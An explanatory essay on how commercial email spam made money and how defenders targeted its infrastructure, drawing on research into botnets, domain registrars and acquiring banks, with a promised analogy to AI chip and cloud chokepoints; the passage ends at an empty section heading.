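# How spam was curbed through payments, networks and mail providers, and whether the lesson applies to AI chips and cloud computing

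## How did spam make money, and what besides the message could defenders attack?

Email spam is unsolicited mail sent in bulk, mostly to advertise goods or defraud its readers. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich et al., 2008) cited an estimate of more than 120 billion such messages a day. The best-known defence is content filtering, which means identifying spam by its text, links or attachments. Besides a message that gets past the filter, a commercial spammer needs computers to send from, a domain name, a web server, a shop, a bank that accepts card payments and somebody to post the goods. Some of these resources were chokepoints, meaning that many spammers needed them, few suppliers provided them, and replacements were slow or costly to obtain. This history is relevant to advanced AI, which also depends on a small number of chip and cloud computing suppliers.

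Much of the public evidence on spam's finances comes from studies published between 2008 and 2012 by one group of researchers, mainly at the University of California's San Diego and Berkeley campuses. Because the studies share authors and methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Late in the series, however, the group obtained the spam businesses' own financial records and could check its earlier estimates against them.

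### One purchase from email to parcel

On 27 October 2010 Grum, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's control), delivered an email titled "VIAGRA Official Site". *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced the sale behind it. The email contained a picture of pills and prices, and clicking it sent the reader's browser to a Russian (.ru) domain registered nine days earlier. A name server in China translated the domain into the numerical address of a machine in Brazil, which served the "Pharmacy Express" storefront.

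Pharmacy Express was a brand of Mailien, an affiliate programme based in Russia. Such programmes run the shop, the payment and the delivery, and pay spammers a commission for the customers they bring. At the checkout, the storefront passed the buyer to a separate payment site, served from Turkey, which took the card details and issued an order number. The buyer's card issuer then transferred the money to the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on a merchant's behalf. In this case it was Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India. The domain was still working when the researchers wrote up the case.

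Levchenko and colleagues call this sequence the spam value chain and divide it into three stages. Advertising gets the message in front of a reader. Click support consists of the domains, name servers and web servers that take the reader to the shop's website. Realisation covers taking payment and delivering the goods. Ten years earlier one spammer might have handled nearly all of this, but by 2010 specialists had taken over most of the steps, and some botnet operators rented out their networks by contract.

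The split between spammer and shop suited both, as *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) describes. The shop's affiliate programme paid only for completed sales, so it could let hundreds of affiliates try out ways of attracting customers without paying for those that failed. It also kept its distance from the crime of infecting other people's computers. The affiliate did not have to supply pills or deal with banks, and if one programme closed, he could use the same botnet to advertise another. Shutting down one programme therefore left the spammer's main investment intact.

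### How filtering worked, and the arithmetic of sending more

A content filter scores each incoming message. In a simple statistical design, the operator starts with a large collection of mail that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate messages, and counts how often each word or link appears in each group. The program then combines those frequencies for everything in a new message. A drug name that is common in spam and rare elsewhere raises the score, and a colleague's name lowers it. Messages that score above a threshold go to the junk folder or are discarded. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also loses more real mail, which limits how far operators can tighten the filter. Spammers responded by varying the wording. The Storm botnet, which Kanich and colleagues studied, sent out templates in a small macro language, and each infected computer filled in random elements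 so that no two recipients got quite the same text. Spammers also sent more copies to make up for those the filters stopped, since each extra copy cost almost nothing.

How far volume helps depends on the spammer's profit, which one line can express:

profit = N × d × b × m − C

Here N is the number of messages sent, d the share delivered, b the share of delivered messages that lead to a purchase, m the commission per sale and C the spammer's costs.

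*Spamalytics* measured how often spam led to attempted purchases. The researchers ran eight machines inside the Storm botnet that relayed orders from the operators' servers to the computers sending the spam. They altered the orders so that the spam linked to a copy they had built of the advertised pharmacy. The copy returned an error when visitors clicked the checkout button, so nobody handed over a card number. Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the botnet tried to send 347,590,389 pharmacy messages under these altered orders. Receiving mail servers accepted about 82.7 million, or 23.8%. Some 10,500 people visited the site and 28 of them tried to buy, with baskets worth $2,731.88 in total. The team counted each attempt as a sale, though it could not know whether the cards would have worked.

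The average purchase was about $98. If the affiliate keeps half, as Kanich and colleagues assumed, m is about $49, and b is 28 divided by 82.7 million, or one sale for roughly every three million messages accepted. The campaign therefore earned its sender about $1,366. Sending the messages at the going retail price of just under $80 per million would have cost about $27,000, twenty times that income. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves, over machines they already controlled, so that an extra million messages cost them almost nothing.

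A sender in that position can make up for a better filter by sending more messages. If improved filtering halves d, from 23.8% to 11.9%, the sender can double N, from 347 million to 695 million, and still make 28 sales, because the product of d and N stays the same. Income also depends on the share of orders whose payment goes through. If that share is zero, the sender earns nothing at any volume and still has to pay C.

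The contrast is real, but it somewhat overstates the spammer's advantage. Only 61.5% of the addresses in the pharmacy campaign were unique, so doubling the volume would have meant emailing many of the same people again, presumably with falling returns. Heavy sending also exposed the infected computers. Of the Storm machines that first appeared on a major blocklist (a shared list of internet addresses from which mail servers refuse mail) after receiving their orders, half appeared within an hour and a half.

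A filter can be good enough to defeat bulk sending. The researchers planted test accounts among the recipients and found that 0.00683% of the pharmacy messages sent to Gmail reached the inbox, or roughly one in 15,000. Yahoo's figure was 0.00173%, and at Hotmail none arrived. These results come from one campaign over a few weeks, and Kanich and colleagues warn against using them to rank the services. They also found many smaller mail domains that seemed to have no effective defence. Sending spam in bulk was still profitable in 2008 partly because filtering was so uneven.

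The conversion rate calls for the same caution. It rests on just 28 sales, and the authors strongly advise against applying it to other campaigns. They extrapolated only to the whole Storm botnet. Their machines had handled about 1.5% of it, so all of Storm might have brought in $7,000 a day in pharmacy sales, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was running, and about $3.5 million in a year of continuous sending. An IBM representative had put Storm's earnings at millions of dollars a day.

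### What order numbers and stolen ledgers revealed

*Show Me the Money* (2011), by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, produced a better estimate of the market by using the order numbers that shops gave their customers. Most shop software numbers orders by adding one to a counter. A researcher who buys something on Monday and again on Friday can therefore subtract the first order number from the second to get the number of orders the whole programme took in between, whichever affiliate brought them in.

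The team tested the idea by placing pairs of orders seconds apart. At eight of the ten programmes it studied, every pair got consecutive numbers. GlavMed, a large pharmacy programme, once skipped a number, most likely because a real customer had ordered in between. RX-Promotion, another pharmacy programme, increased its order numbers by two each time, so the researchers halved its totals. From purchases in January and February 2011, they estimated that seven pharmacy programmes together received more than 82,000 orders a month, and three sellers of counterfeit software more than 37,000.

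Estimating revenue from orders required a guess at the average order value. Weighting each product's price by its popularity gave monthly estimates from $340,000 for a programme called Online Pharmacy to $2.4 million for EvaPharmacy, and about $6 million for the seven pharmacies together. The paper estimates that spam-advertised pharmacies took in many tens of millions of dollars a year, far less than the world was spending annually on anti-spam technology.

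The accounts leaked because of a feud between the owners of RX-Promotion and those of GlavMed and its sister programme SpamIt, which catered to email spammers. People on each side broke into the other's systems and passed the data around. The journalist Brian Krebs writes in Krebs on Security's *PharmaLeaks* (2012) that three databases "had fallen into my lap" and that he gave them to the researchers, who made him a co-author. The databases cover more than $185 million in sales, most of it between 2007 and 2010. McCoy and colleagues could not rule out selective tampering with the stolen data. But the tables were consistent with one another and with separate chat logs, and every purchase the team had made from the three programmes in that period appeared in the right database with the right details.

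The ledgers showed that the order-number method was reasonably accurate. Because shoppers abandon baskets and banks decline cards, the number of completed orders was between 8% and 35% lower than the method implied. But the average order was larger than the $100 the researchers had assumed in some of their estimates, so the two errors largely cancelled. Revenue estimates that used the $100 figure came within 6% of actual revenue for GlavMed and 13% for SpamIt.

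*PharmaLeaks* also contains a full balance sheet for RX-Promotion from March to September 2010, when its revenue was $7.8 million. Direct costs were 70.8% of revenue. The largest was affiliate commissions, at 38.1% of revenue, followed by goods and shipping at 17.6% and payment processing at 13.2%. Indirect costs such as staff, customer service, servers, domains, marketing and fines took another 12.8%, and the owners kept 16.3%.

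Those percentages describe one programme over seven months, during which its payments were disrupted. On 10 May a complaint from Visa led an Icelandic bank to close the accounts RX-Promotion used to sell controlled drugs, and the programme did not find a substitute until 2 August. It made a loss in at least one month of the gap, but kept more than 30% in September, its best month. In their chats, the operators of GlavMed and SpamIt put their own net margin at 10% to 20%, a range McCoy and colleagues take as typical of a successful programme. That margin covers only the shop. RX-Promotion's 38.1% in commissions went to the spammers, who had to pay for botnets and other expenses out of it.

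Affiliates' income was very unequal. In each of the three programmes, the top tenth of affiliates generated 75% to 90% of revenue. The median SpamIt affiliate earned $3,320 a year in commission and the median GlavMed affiliate $292, while the five most successful made over $1 million each in twelve months. Even the affiliate whom the researchers identify as the operator of the Storm botnet received only $169,000 for advertising SpamIt's sites directly. The earlier extrapolation would have given Storm's pharmacy spam about $1.75 million a year in commissions. He may have rented the botnet to others or worked for programmes outside the leak, but the gap is a good reason to treat the $3.5 million estimate as a rough guess.

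Demand showed no sign of falling. Just under a million people had bought from GlavMed or SpamIt, and new customers kept arriving at a steady rate. Repeat orders brought in 27% of GlavMed's revenue and 38% of SpamIt's. Three quarters of the orders came from the United States. A campaign to persuade people not to buy would have had to reach a great many customers, a fair number of whom were apparently satisfied.

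### The resources within a defender's reach

Because spammers had thin margins and persistent customers, the resources behind the sale look like a more promising target. Levchenko and colleagues propose judging any attack on these resources by the burden on the defender of carrying it out and the burden on the spammer of recovering from it. The spammer's burden is the money and time needed to replace the lost resource, plus the sales he forgoes in the meantime. The number of alternatives varied widely, from thousands of hosting companies to the three banks that handled payment for over 95% of the goods in the study. A defender could remove a resource for everyone, usually called a takedown, or take the easier step of blocking it for some users, as a blocklist does.

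For the Pharmacy Express sale, the possible targets were these:

| Resource | In this sale | What a defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| The message | A picture of pills with a link | Filter it by content |
| Sending machines | The Grum botnet | Refuse mail from their addresses, or cut the botnet off from the servers that give it orders |
| Domain name | A .ru name, nine days old | Have the registrar, the company that sold the name, suspend it |
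| Name server | A machine in China | Have the hosting company shut it down |
| Web server | A machine in Brazil | Have the hosting company shut it down, or press the networks that connect that company to the internet |
| Affiliate programme | Mailien, in Russia | Sue or prosecute its operators |
| Card payment | An account at Azerigazbank, in Azerbaijan | Have the bank close the account, or have buyers' banks refuse to pay it |
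| Goods and delivery | A supplier in Chennai, India | Stop the supplier or intercept the parcels |

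## Which link in the spam business was hardest to replace?

The bank account that received customers' card payments was probably the hardest resource for spammers to replace. Levchenko and colleagues based this view, in *Click Trajectories*, on who supplied each resource behind a large share of the spam of late 2010 and how quickly they estimated a spammer could find another supplier. Many of the same researchers also studied two crackdowns on domain names, after which spammers carried on with names bought elsewhere.

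### From a billion links to 13 banks

Between 1 August and 31 October 2010, the team collected 968,918,303 web addresses that spammers had advertised. Seven of its sources were feeds from outside partners, including commercial anti-spam companies, and the rest were bot programs that the researchers ran and monitored. Many addresses were repeats. They contained 17.8 million domains, but even that count overstated the variety, because more than 13 million came from the Rustock botnet, whose operators had been sending out made-up names to clog the blocklists.

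Automated browsers opened the links within half an hour of their arrival, followed any redirects and saved the final page. A separate program recorded the name servers and web servers behind each domain. The team covered the domains used in 98% of the links, though it did not open every link.

Thousands of these domains led to copies of the same few shops. Software broke each page's code into short fragments and grouped two pages together if at least three quarters of their combined fragments appeared in both. The researchers used keywords such as Viagra, Rolex and Microsoft to find the groups selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or software, then wrote search patterns to recognise the shop software of particular affiliate programmes. They identified 45 programmes and store brands, which used 69,002 domains and accounted for 38% of all the addresses collected.

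A web page does not show which bank will take the payment, so the team had to place orders to find out. It attempted 120, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and bought only non-prescription products and software for which it already had licences. Banks authorised 76 of the payments, 56 of them settled, and all but seven of the settled orders arrived. The card issuer shared its transaction records, each of which contained a number identifying the acquiring bank. The paper reports 13 banks in the 76 records, though its table lists 14.

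The researchers used those few orders to estimate each bank's share of all spam, assuming that every shop in a programme used the same bank. Their repeat orders supported this assumption, with two exceptions. They weighted each programme by its share of the spam they had received. Three programmes that used Azerigazbank (RX-Promotion, Mailien and GlavMed) accounted for about 59% of the spam, and smaller ones brought the bank's share above 60%. Most of the team's orders from ZedCash, a group of herbal and replica brands with 19% of the spam, went through a bank in St Kitts and Nevis. EvaPharmacy and Online Pharmacy, with 14%, used DnB Nord in Latvia. Adding up such shares gave the study's figure of over 95% for three banks.

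That percentage measures advertising rather than money, so a programme that sent a lot of spam but sold little would count heavily in it. The orders were also not a random sample. Chris Kanich, one of the researchers, explained in the comments under Bruce Schneier's *Spam as a Business* (2011) that the team chose them to reach as many programmes as possible. This is a reasonable way to find out which bank a programme uses, but it could easily miss a bank that handled only some of the programme's sales. Since every card was a Visa card, the orders also didn't show which banks handled Mastercard payments.

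### Concentrated suppliers that were easy to replace

As a formula, the burden on a spammer who loses a resource is:

spammer's loss = replacement price + (daily income × days without the resource)

Levchenko and colleagues could not measure every quantity in the comparison, but they thought the resources differed enough for rough figures to show which was hardest to replace. According to its leaked accounts, RX-Promotion took in about $36,000 a day in 2010. Spam for it used 10,585 domains during the three-month study, so losing one would have cost little more than the price of another. Five days without card payments would have cost it about $180,000 in sales, minus any purchases customers came back to make later.

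A defender also has to consider how many companies must cooperate. A single Russian registrar, NauNet, had sold almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, and suspending them all would have interrupted a large part of the trade. But spammers could have bought replacements from about 900 other companies accredited to sell domains with general endings such as .com, and many names cost less than a dollar in bulk.

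Hosting was concentrated too. More than 80% of the spam led to sites on just 100 internet addresses, and the Romanian company Evolva Telecom hosted over 10% of the web servers. But spammers could choose among thousands of hosting companies. "Bulletproof" hosts, which ignore complaints for a higher price, charged as little as $30 a month. Spammers could also route visitors through other people's infected computers, for about $200 per thousand machines in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia. Some rotated a single domain among thousands of these machines, so shutting down any one of them made little difference. The servers that controlled botnets were a separate target from those that hosted the shops. Spam did fall sharply for a time in 2008, after networks disconnected McColo, a company that hosted many of these control servers.

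The goods came from 13 suppliers, the same as the number of banks the researchers counted. All but one of the shipments of pharmaceutical tablets came from India, and the replicas came from China. Levchenko and colleagues saw no clear bottleneck in supply and supposed that there were many other suppliers. But they had ordered only a few products and did not test how quickly a programme could find a new source of pills.

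A supplier was a chokepoint only if spammers had few alternatives to it, which market share does not show. NauNet could hold 40% of the market one month and lose it the next without much harm to its customers. The total number of suppliers does not show it either. There were thousands of banks and only about 900 accredited registrars, but banks were harder to replace because few would knowingly serve merchants the card industry regards as high-risk. Stefan Savage, another of the researchers, argued similarly in the comments under Schneier's post that the number of banks matters somewhat, but that the time and capital needed to build a relationship with one matter most.

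### Two crackdowns on domain names

*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) examined what spammers did when domain names became harder to get or keep. One of its two cases concerns a registry, which manages all the domain names with a particular ending and sets the terms on which registrars sell them.

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the registry for .cn, offered domain names for one yuan, or about 15 US cents, for much of 2007 and 2008 and asked for little documentation. On 11 December 2009, it announced new rules that took effect three days later. Buyers had to submit a paper application with a business licence and an identity card, and individuals could no longer register names, as Krebs on Security (2010) reported. The lowest price rose to 69 yuan, or about $10.

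Liu and colleagues looked up the registration dates of 1,000 domains from their spam feeds and tracked which endings appeared in new spam. Spammers stopped buying .cn names almost immediately, and from mid-January they were registering Russian .ru names at about the old .cn rate. For about six weeks they kept advertising the .cn names they already owned, then switched to .ru within a week in late January. The total volume of spam did not change. Much of the fall in .cn registrations came shortly before the announcement, and the researchers suspect some spammers had advance notice.

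Other observers saw the same shift. Virus Bulletin's *Spammers move from China to Russia* (2010) cites data from the security company Symantec in which .cn names had almost vanished from spam, while .ru names appeared in 40% of messages on some days. Krebs on Security also published a count by Andy Fried of the Internet Systems Consortium, which maintains software for the domain name system. On one day in March 2010, Fried's spam traps caught 1,366 recently registered pharmacy domains ending in .ru, 491 in .com and 18 in .cn.

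The new rules also inconvenienced ordinary Chinese users. According to Matthew Hines's *Spammers May Be Hoping for Looser China Net Policies* (2010), the outcry was so strong that by late January the government was reconsidering the ban on individuals. In April 2010, Russia also began requiring a passport or business papers from buyers, but the rule seems to have had little effect at first. Bradley Anstis of the security company M86 told the trade publication CIO that nobody was enforcing it.

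The other case in the study was narrower. eNom, a registrar with over 8% of the world market, had a reputation for ignoring complaints about illegal pharmacies. On 21 September 2010 it agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks whether internet pharmacies are lawful. eNom then began putting pharmacy domains on hold, which stops them from working. Up to 28 January 2011 it put 7,110 .com names on hold for all reasons, so at most that many .com names were held because of the agreement.

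From the data behind *Click Trajectories*, the researchers had a list of 14,286 .com domains that definitely led to spam-advertised pharmacies. Only 1,223 of them, or 9%, were registered with eNom. By the end of January these had met the following fates:

| What happened to the eNom pharmacy domains | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| eNom put them on hold | 825 | 67% |
| They were still active | 190 | 16% |
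| Their owners moved them to another registrar | 151 | 12% |
| They had left the .com directory for other reasons | 57 | 5% |

In late October RX-Promotion moved 100 of its domains to another registrar, Realtime, over three days, apparently to keep eNom from seizing them. Most owners did not move their domains. Liu and colleagues suggest that only a few names were valuable enough to be worth moving, for instance because search engines already ranked them well.

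The agreement hurt the spammers who lost names, but a good part of eNom's removals might have happened anyway. In the study, 72% of the pharmacy domains registered with eNom disappeared before their registration ran out, but so did 47% of those registered with other companies. eNom was also slow, placing most of the holds on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the researchers had finished collecting the domains. An earlier study of the Storm botnet had found that spammers advertised a domain for less than six days on average. If these pharmacies followed the same pattern, spammers had stopped advertising many of the names long before eNom acted.

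Recent research on phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or card details) suggests that price still influences where abusers buy domains. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28,000 phishing domains that blocklists had picked up between August 2023 and January 2024. Across combinations of registrar and domain ending, each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious registrations, and strict conditions on who could register with 63% fewer. How quickly a registrar removed bad domains made little difference. Because the study compared sellers, it does not show whether total abuse would fall if every seller raised prices. Total abuse did not fall after the change at .cn. Domain names are also still plentiful. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* counts nearly 85 million new names with generic endings in 2025, 8.5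 million of which were on blocklists by mid-May 2026.

Liu and colleagues concluded that local action would keep failing and that stricter registration rules had to come from ICANN, which accredits registrars and oversees the domain name system. But ICANN does not set anti-abuse policy for national endings such as .cn and .ru. Nosyk and colleagues explain that those rules depend on local regulation and on what each registry chooses to do. A global rule for .com and similar endings would therefore not have covered the .cn and .ru names that spammers were using in 2010.

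### Why a bank account took longer to replace

A shop that wants to take card payments needs a merchant account at an acquiring bank. Opening one directly involves the bank, the card network and usually a payment processor, and their checks take several days or weeks. A shop can save time by going through a processor that lets merchants use its own accounts. Levchenko and colleagues looked for such middlemen, including one that advertised ready-made shell companies, and found none that would provide a working account in less than five days. These providers also insisted on a large holdback, which is revenue kept from the shop to cover refunds and fines. A shop that lost its account could therefore lose money it had already earned as well as missing sales.

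The researchers kept buying from the main programmes for four months after the study. Many programmes still used the same bank. Others had switched, mostly in January or February 2011, but almost always to a bank the researchers had already seen. EvaPharmacy, for example, had moved to B&N Bank in Russia. When one order from a smaller pharmacy programme failed, the payment system promptly retried it through two other banks, both of which the researchers had also seen before. The only new bank was Bank Standard in Azerbaijan. RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Mailien all seem to have moved there from Azerigazbank around 25 January.

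Levchenko and colleagues take this as evidence that few banks were available. The pattern fits that reading, but the purchases do not show why any programme moved or whether it lost sales. Three of the largest programmes found a new bank, in the same country and at about the same time. RX-Promotion's experience in 2010 is a better indication of how disruptive a forced move could be. It needed twelve weeks to replace its accounts for controlled drugs, though it was only one programme and the product was particularly risky.

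The banks willing to handle these payments also changed over the years. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that by 25 May 2011 DnB Nord's Norwegian parent had confirmed that the Latvian bank no longer worked with the customer in question. Five years later Damon McCoy, another of the *Click Trajectories* researchers, bought 300 fake luxury goods online. Tom Simonite's *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks* (2016) reports that those three banks handled 97% of the payments. The counterfeit trade still depended on a few banks, but they were far larger than the earlier ones.

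### A blocklist for banks

One way to exploit the shortage of banks was to press acquiring banks to drop spammers as customers. Levchenko and colleagues expected this to be slow, probably taking longer than spammers would need to find a new bank. They also doubted that selling the goods was illegal in every country where the banks operated. Spammers often claimed that they were meeting a real need in the West and that the campaign against them was meant to protect Western companies. Some people in the banks' countries sympathized with that argument.

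The paper therefore recommends acting through the buyers' banks. For certain kinds of online purchase, American card issuers would refuse to pay acquiring banks known to serve spam-advertised shops. Investigators would keep the list of these banks up to date by placing test orders. US banks were already refusing some payments to online gambling sites.

The proposal's main attraction was that issuers could block a new bank faster than a shop could replace it. Savage told Krebs on Security in June 2011 that setting up a new banking relationship took "a week at light speed", whereas he could tell within seconds that a pharmacy had switched banks. If issuers took a day to block each new bank and a shop took five days to find another, a shop that looked for banks one at a time could take cards on only about one day in six.

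Domain blocking failed even when it was fast. Blocklists caught the Storm botnet's pharmacy domains within 18 minutes on average, but its operators had registered them in batches weeks ahead and could switch to the next one. A programme could try to stockpile bank accounts in the same way, but each account would take more time and money to set up than a domain, and only a limited number of banks were willing to open one.

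An issuer could single out these payments because each one carries a code for the type of merchant. All the software orders in the study had the code for computer software shops, and 85% of the pharmacy orders had the code for drug stores. "Click Trajectories" suggests that Visa's fines for false codes may explain why the coding was accurate. ZedCash's replica and herbal sales carried a vaguer code for direct marketing, so blocking payments with that code would have risked stopping unrelated purchases.

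Few card issuers would have had to take part. Krebs on Security sorted nearly $70 million of GlavMed sales by the bank that had issued the buyer's card and found that seven issuers accounted for more than half, with Bank of America accounting for at least 15% of the total. Igor Gusev, GlavMed's founder, told Krebs that if somebody could cut off the merchant accounts, online pharmacies "would be dead within two years". Gusev's inside knowledge of the business makes this admission telling, but it is still only a forecast.

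Savage acknowledged under Schneier's post that issuers might have no reason to cooperate. The campaign that followed relied mainly on brand owners, who complained to the card networks and had individual merchant accounts closed.

### Spam that did not need a merchant account

In May 2011, Virus Bulletin warned against suggestions in some press coverage of *Click Trajectories* that closing three banks would end spam. It pointed out that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and that a significant part of spam did not directly sell anything. Phishers make money from stolen passwords and account details, and spammers who spread malware gain control of more computers, so neither needs a bank to accept a victim's card payment.

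The study did not cover such messages. It dealt with pharmaceuticals, replicas and software, and left out pornography and gambling, citing institutional and procedural reasons. The 45 programmes it identified accounted for 38% of the addresses collected, so its 95% figure applies only to that part of the spam.

Savage agreed that targeting payments could not be a complete answer. In his replies under Schneier's post, he wrote that stopping all spam would never be cost-effective, and that the sensible aim was to find the cheapest way to reduce it to an acceptable level. The same banks also mattered to at least one fraud outside the study. In July 2011, Krebs on Security reported that Azerbaijani banks had come to dominate card payments for fake antivirus software too.

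## What happened when card networks closed spammers' merchant accounts?

From November 2011, brand owners used a new complaints procedure to make banks close the merchant accounts of shops that spammers advertised. The campaign seriously hurt sellers of counterfeit software. Most pharmacies that lost an account found another bank, though moving could be expensive. The main evidence is *Priceless* (2012), by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues. All but one of its authors had worked on *Click Trajectories*, so they were testing their own idea.

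### Who carries the risk in a card payment

A Visa or Mastercard purchase involves five parties: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the merchant and the merchant's bank, called the acquiring bank. When a customer enters her card details, the merchant sends them to the acquiring bank with the price. The acquiring bank then sends a request over the card network to the issuing bank, which is identified by the first six digits of the card number. Before approving or declining the payment, the issuing bank can check the amount, the customer's available funds, the acquiring bank and its country, and the code for the merchant's type of business. If it approves the payment, it sets the money aside and typically transfers it about a day later, in a batch with other payments.

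Cardholders can dispute a payment many months after making it, and if the merchant has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank must cover the refund and the fees. Many banks therefore turn away online pharmacies and other businesses they consider high-risk. Those that accept them charge heavily. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of each sale, while a high-risk seller might pay a middleman 10% or more, plus monthly fees and up to $2 per transaction.

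The holdback gives the bank further protection. McCoy and colleagues report that providers of high-risk accounts commonly kept 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days. Once an account has been open that long, the amount in the bank's hands at any moment is:

money held = monthly revenue × share held back × months held

If a shop takes $1 million a month and the bank holds back 10%, the bank holds $300,000 when it keeps each month's share for three months and $600,000 when it keeps it for six. The bank can use this money to pay fines, and a shop accused of a crime may lose all of it. According to *Priceless*, the sum at stake could in many cases exceed $1 million. With a 10% holdback kept for six months, that would require sales of at least $1.7 million a month, which few programmes reached.

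### A penalty for the bank

A bank that earned high fees from these shops had little reason to drop them unless keeping them became expensive. Visa raised the expense in June 2011, when it changed its operating rules as part of its Global Brand Protection Program. It classed pharmacy sales as high-risk and listed unlawful sales of prescription drugs and sales of counterfeit goods as examples of illegal transactions. A bank now needed $100 million in equity capital and good standing in Visa's risk programmes to sign up new high-risk online merchants. Middlemen who dealt with such merchants had to register from December. Visa also increased its fines, which rose with each further violation. As a last resort, it could bar a bank from providing any merchant accounts.

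Someone still had to find the violations. In 2010, brand owners and payment companies negotiated a quicker complaints procedure with the White House's Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator. Under this procedure, a brand owner places a test order for its product at a suspect shop and sends the evidence to the card network. The network identifies the acquiring bank, which took the payment, and demands that it deal with the merchant or face a fine. In September 2011 the International Anti-Counterfeiting Coalition, an association of brand owners, announced a shared portal for submitting these complaints.

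A complaint affected one merchant account, whereas the blocklist that Levchenko and colleagues had proposed would have affected every shop of the same kind at a bank. A complaint also required no help from card issuers.

### Two years of test orders

For *Priceless*, the researchers extended their earlier test purchases to 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 sellers of counterfeit software, over about two years. They attempted 676 orders, and 429 succeeded. The successful payments went through 30 acquiring banks, five of which handled only one or two orders and then did not appear again. The researchers used card issuers' records to identify the merchant account behind each payment. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints against accounts belonging to more than 25 programmes. They again used only Visa cards, and placed few orders between April and August 2011.

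The three banks behind the earlier 95% figure soon lost their position. DnB Nord closed nearly all such accounts in February 2011, and the programmes used Azerigazbank much less after *Click Trajectories* named it. By the second half of the year, many pharmacies were using banks in Georgia and Mauritius and another bank in Latvia. In 2012 some of the pharmacies using banks in Mauritius moved to the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China. Although the banks changed, just twelve handled most of the pharmacy orders over the two years.

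Some programmes had prepared better than others for losing a merchant account. Mailien used one account at a time, and the team's orders failed whenever Mailien was switching to a new one. 33Drugs kept several open, and between July 2011 and January 2012 it put orders through four banks. The spare accounts gave it some protection, but it had to pay extra fees and spend time setting them up.

In November 2011, PharmCash, a modest pharmacy programme, had one account at the State Bank of Mauritius and another at TBC Bank in Georgia. Brand owners complained about both, and within two months the programme had stopped using them. It opened a new account at each bank, lost those after further complaints, and then moved to the two Chinese banks. Two months was unusually slow, as in all but a handful of cases an account disappeared from the researchers' data within 30 days of a complaint.

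### Did the complaints stop shops from taking cards?

Whenever a merchant account dropped out of use, the team recorded what happened to its next order from the same programme. These are the results, with the number of accounts in brackets:

| Account that dropped out of use | Next order went through the same bank | Next order went through a different bank | No further order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
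| All, after a complaint (48) | 5 (10%) | 33 (69%) | 10 (21%) |
| All, without a complaint (185) | 67 (36%) | 84 (45%) | 34 (18%) |
| Software, after a complaint (16) | 2 (13%) | 8 (50%) | 6 (38%) |
| Software, without a complaint (44) | 18 (41%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (18%) |
| Pharmacy, after a complaint (32) | 3 (9%) | 25 (78%) | 4 (13%) |
| Pharmacy, without a complaint (141) | 49 (35%) | 66 (47%) | 26 (18%) |

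Complaints clearly made programmes change banks. The gap between 10% and 36% staying with the same bank is much too large to be chance, and a bank facing fines had good reason to refuse the same customer another account. Some programmes had accounts in reserve: in 13 of the 33 moves that followed a complaint, the programme switched to an account at another bank that researchers had already seen it use.

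McCoy and colleagues conclude that merchant banking is "highly fragile to disruption" if complaints target it carefully, but their table only partly supports this. Of the accounts with complaints, 21% were followed by a complete stop in card payments, compared with 18% of those without, a difference of about one failure among 48 accounts. Among pharmacies, failures were less common after a complaint. Among software sellers, they were about twice as common (38% against 18%), but the higher figure comes from only 16 accounts. If complaints made no difference, a gap at least that wide in that direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The figures are less certain still because several accounts could belong to the same programme.

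The comparison has flaws that could push the result either way. A programme had little reason to abandon a working account, so many of the 185 accounts without complaints probably closed because of other trouble, such as too many disputed payments. This makes complaints look less harmful than they would if compared with normal business. On the other hand, some orders may have failed only because a shop recognised an investigator and turned him away. The table also leaves out how long each programme went without card payments and how much of its holdback it lost, the two harms that had made bank accounts look like a good target.

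### Why software sellers fared worse

The sellers' own messages are stronger evidence than the 16 accounts. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Somebody wrote on a Russian-language forum that "The sun is setting on the OEM era", OEM being the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later somebody announced that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed". This was an exaggeration, since at least two programmes kept their accounts and others found new banks. But the researchers' orders also began to fail much more often around this time.

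The complaints were only part of the reason sellers scrambled for new banks. In the same month, an unrelated banking crisis hit Latvijas Krajbanka, one of four banks that had handled payments for most of the software programmes. The crisis does less to explain why the sellers' difficulties continued, because a large software manufacturer was also pursuing their new accounts.

The software campaign stood out for its persistence. The manufacturer complained about every programme, and complained again whenever one opened a new account. Even a bank that specialised in risky customers could expect trouble within weeks of accepting one of these sellers. Losing accounts also cut into the sellers' profits. If an account lasts only a month and the bank keeps the holdback, the shop loses 10% of that month's revenue. For a business with RX-Promotion's margin of 16.3%, that loss alone would wipe out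 more than half of the month's profit, before counting the cost of a new account and the days without sales.

Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, which McCoy and colleagues attribute to the trade being larger, more sophisticated and more profitable. A pharmacy that lost its merchant account had reason to hope its next one would last. A partial campaign may also send customers and spammers to the shops it misses, making those shops' accounts more valuable. Even so, pharmacy affiliates complained bitterly. One wrote in March 2012 that Visa was "burning us with napalm" and that most programmes had many declined and cancelled orders.

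A complainant could get a shop's merchant account closed within weeks by making a purchase of a few tens of dollars, and the shop lost far more. Complainants also had to identify the programmes, obtain fresh cards and follow up on each new account, all of which took more work as the shops became more careful.

### How the shops adapted

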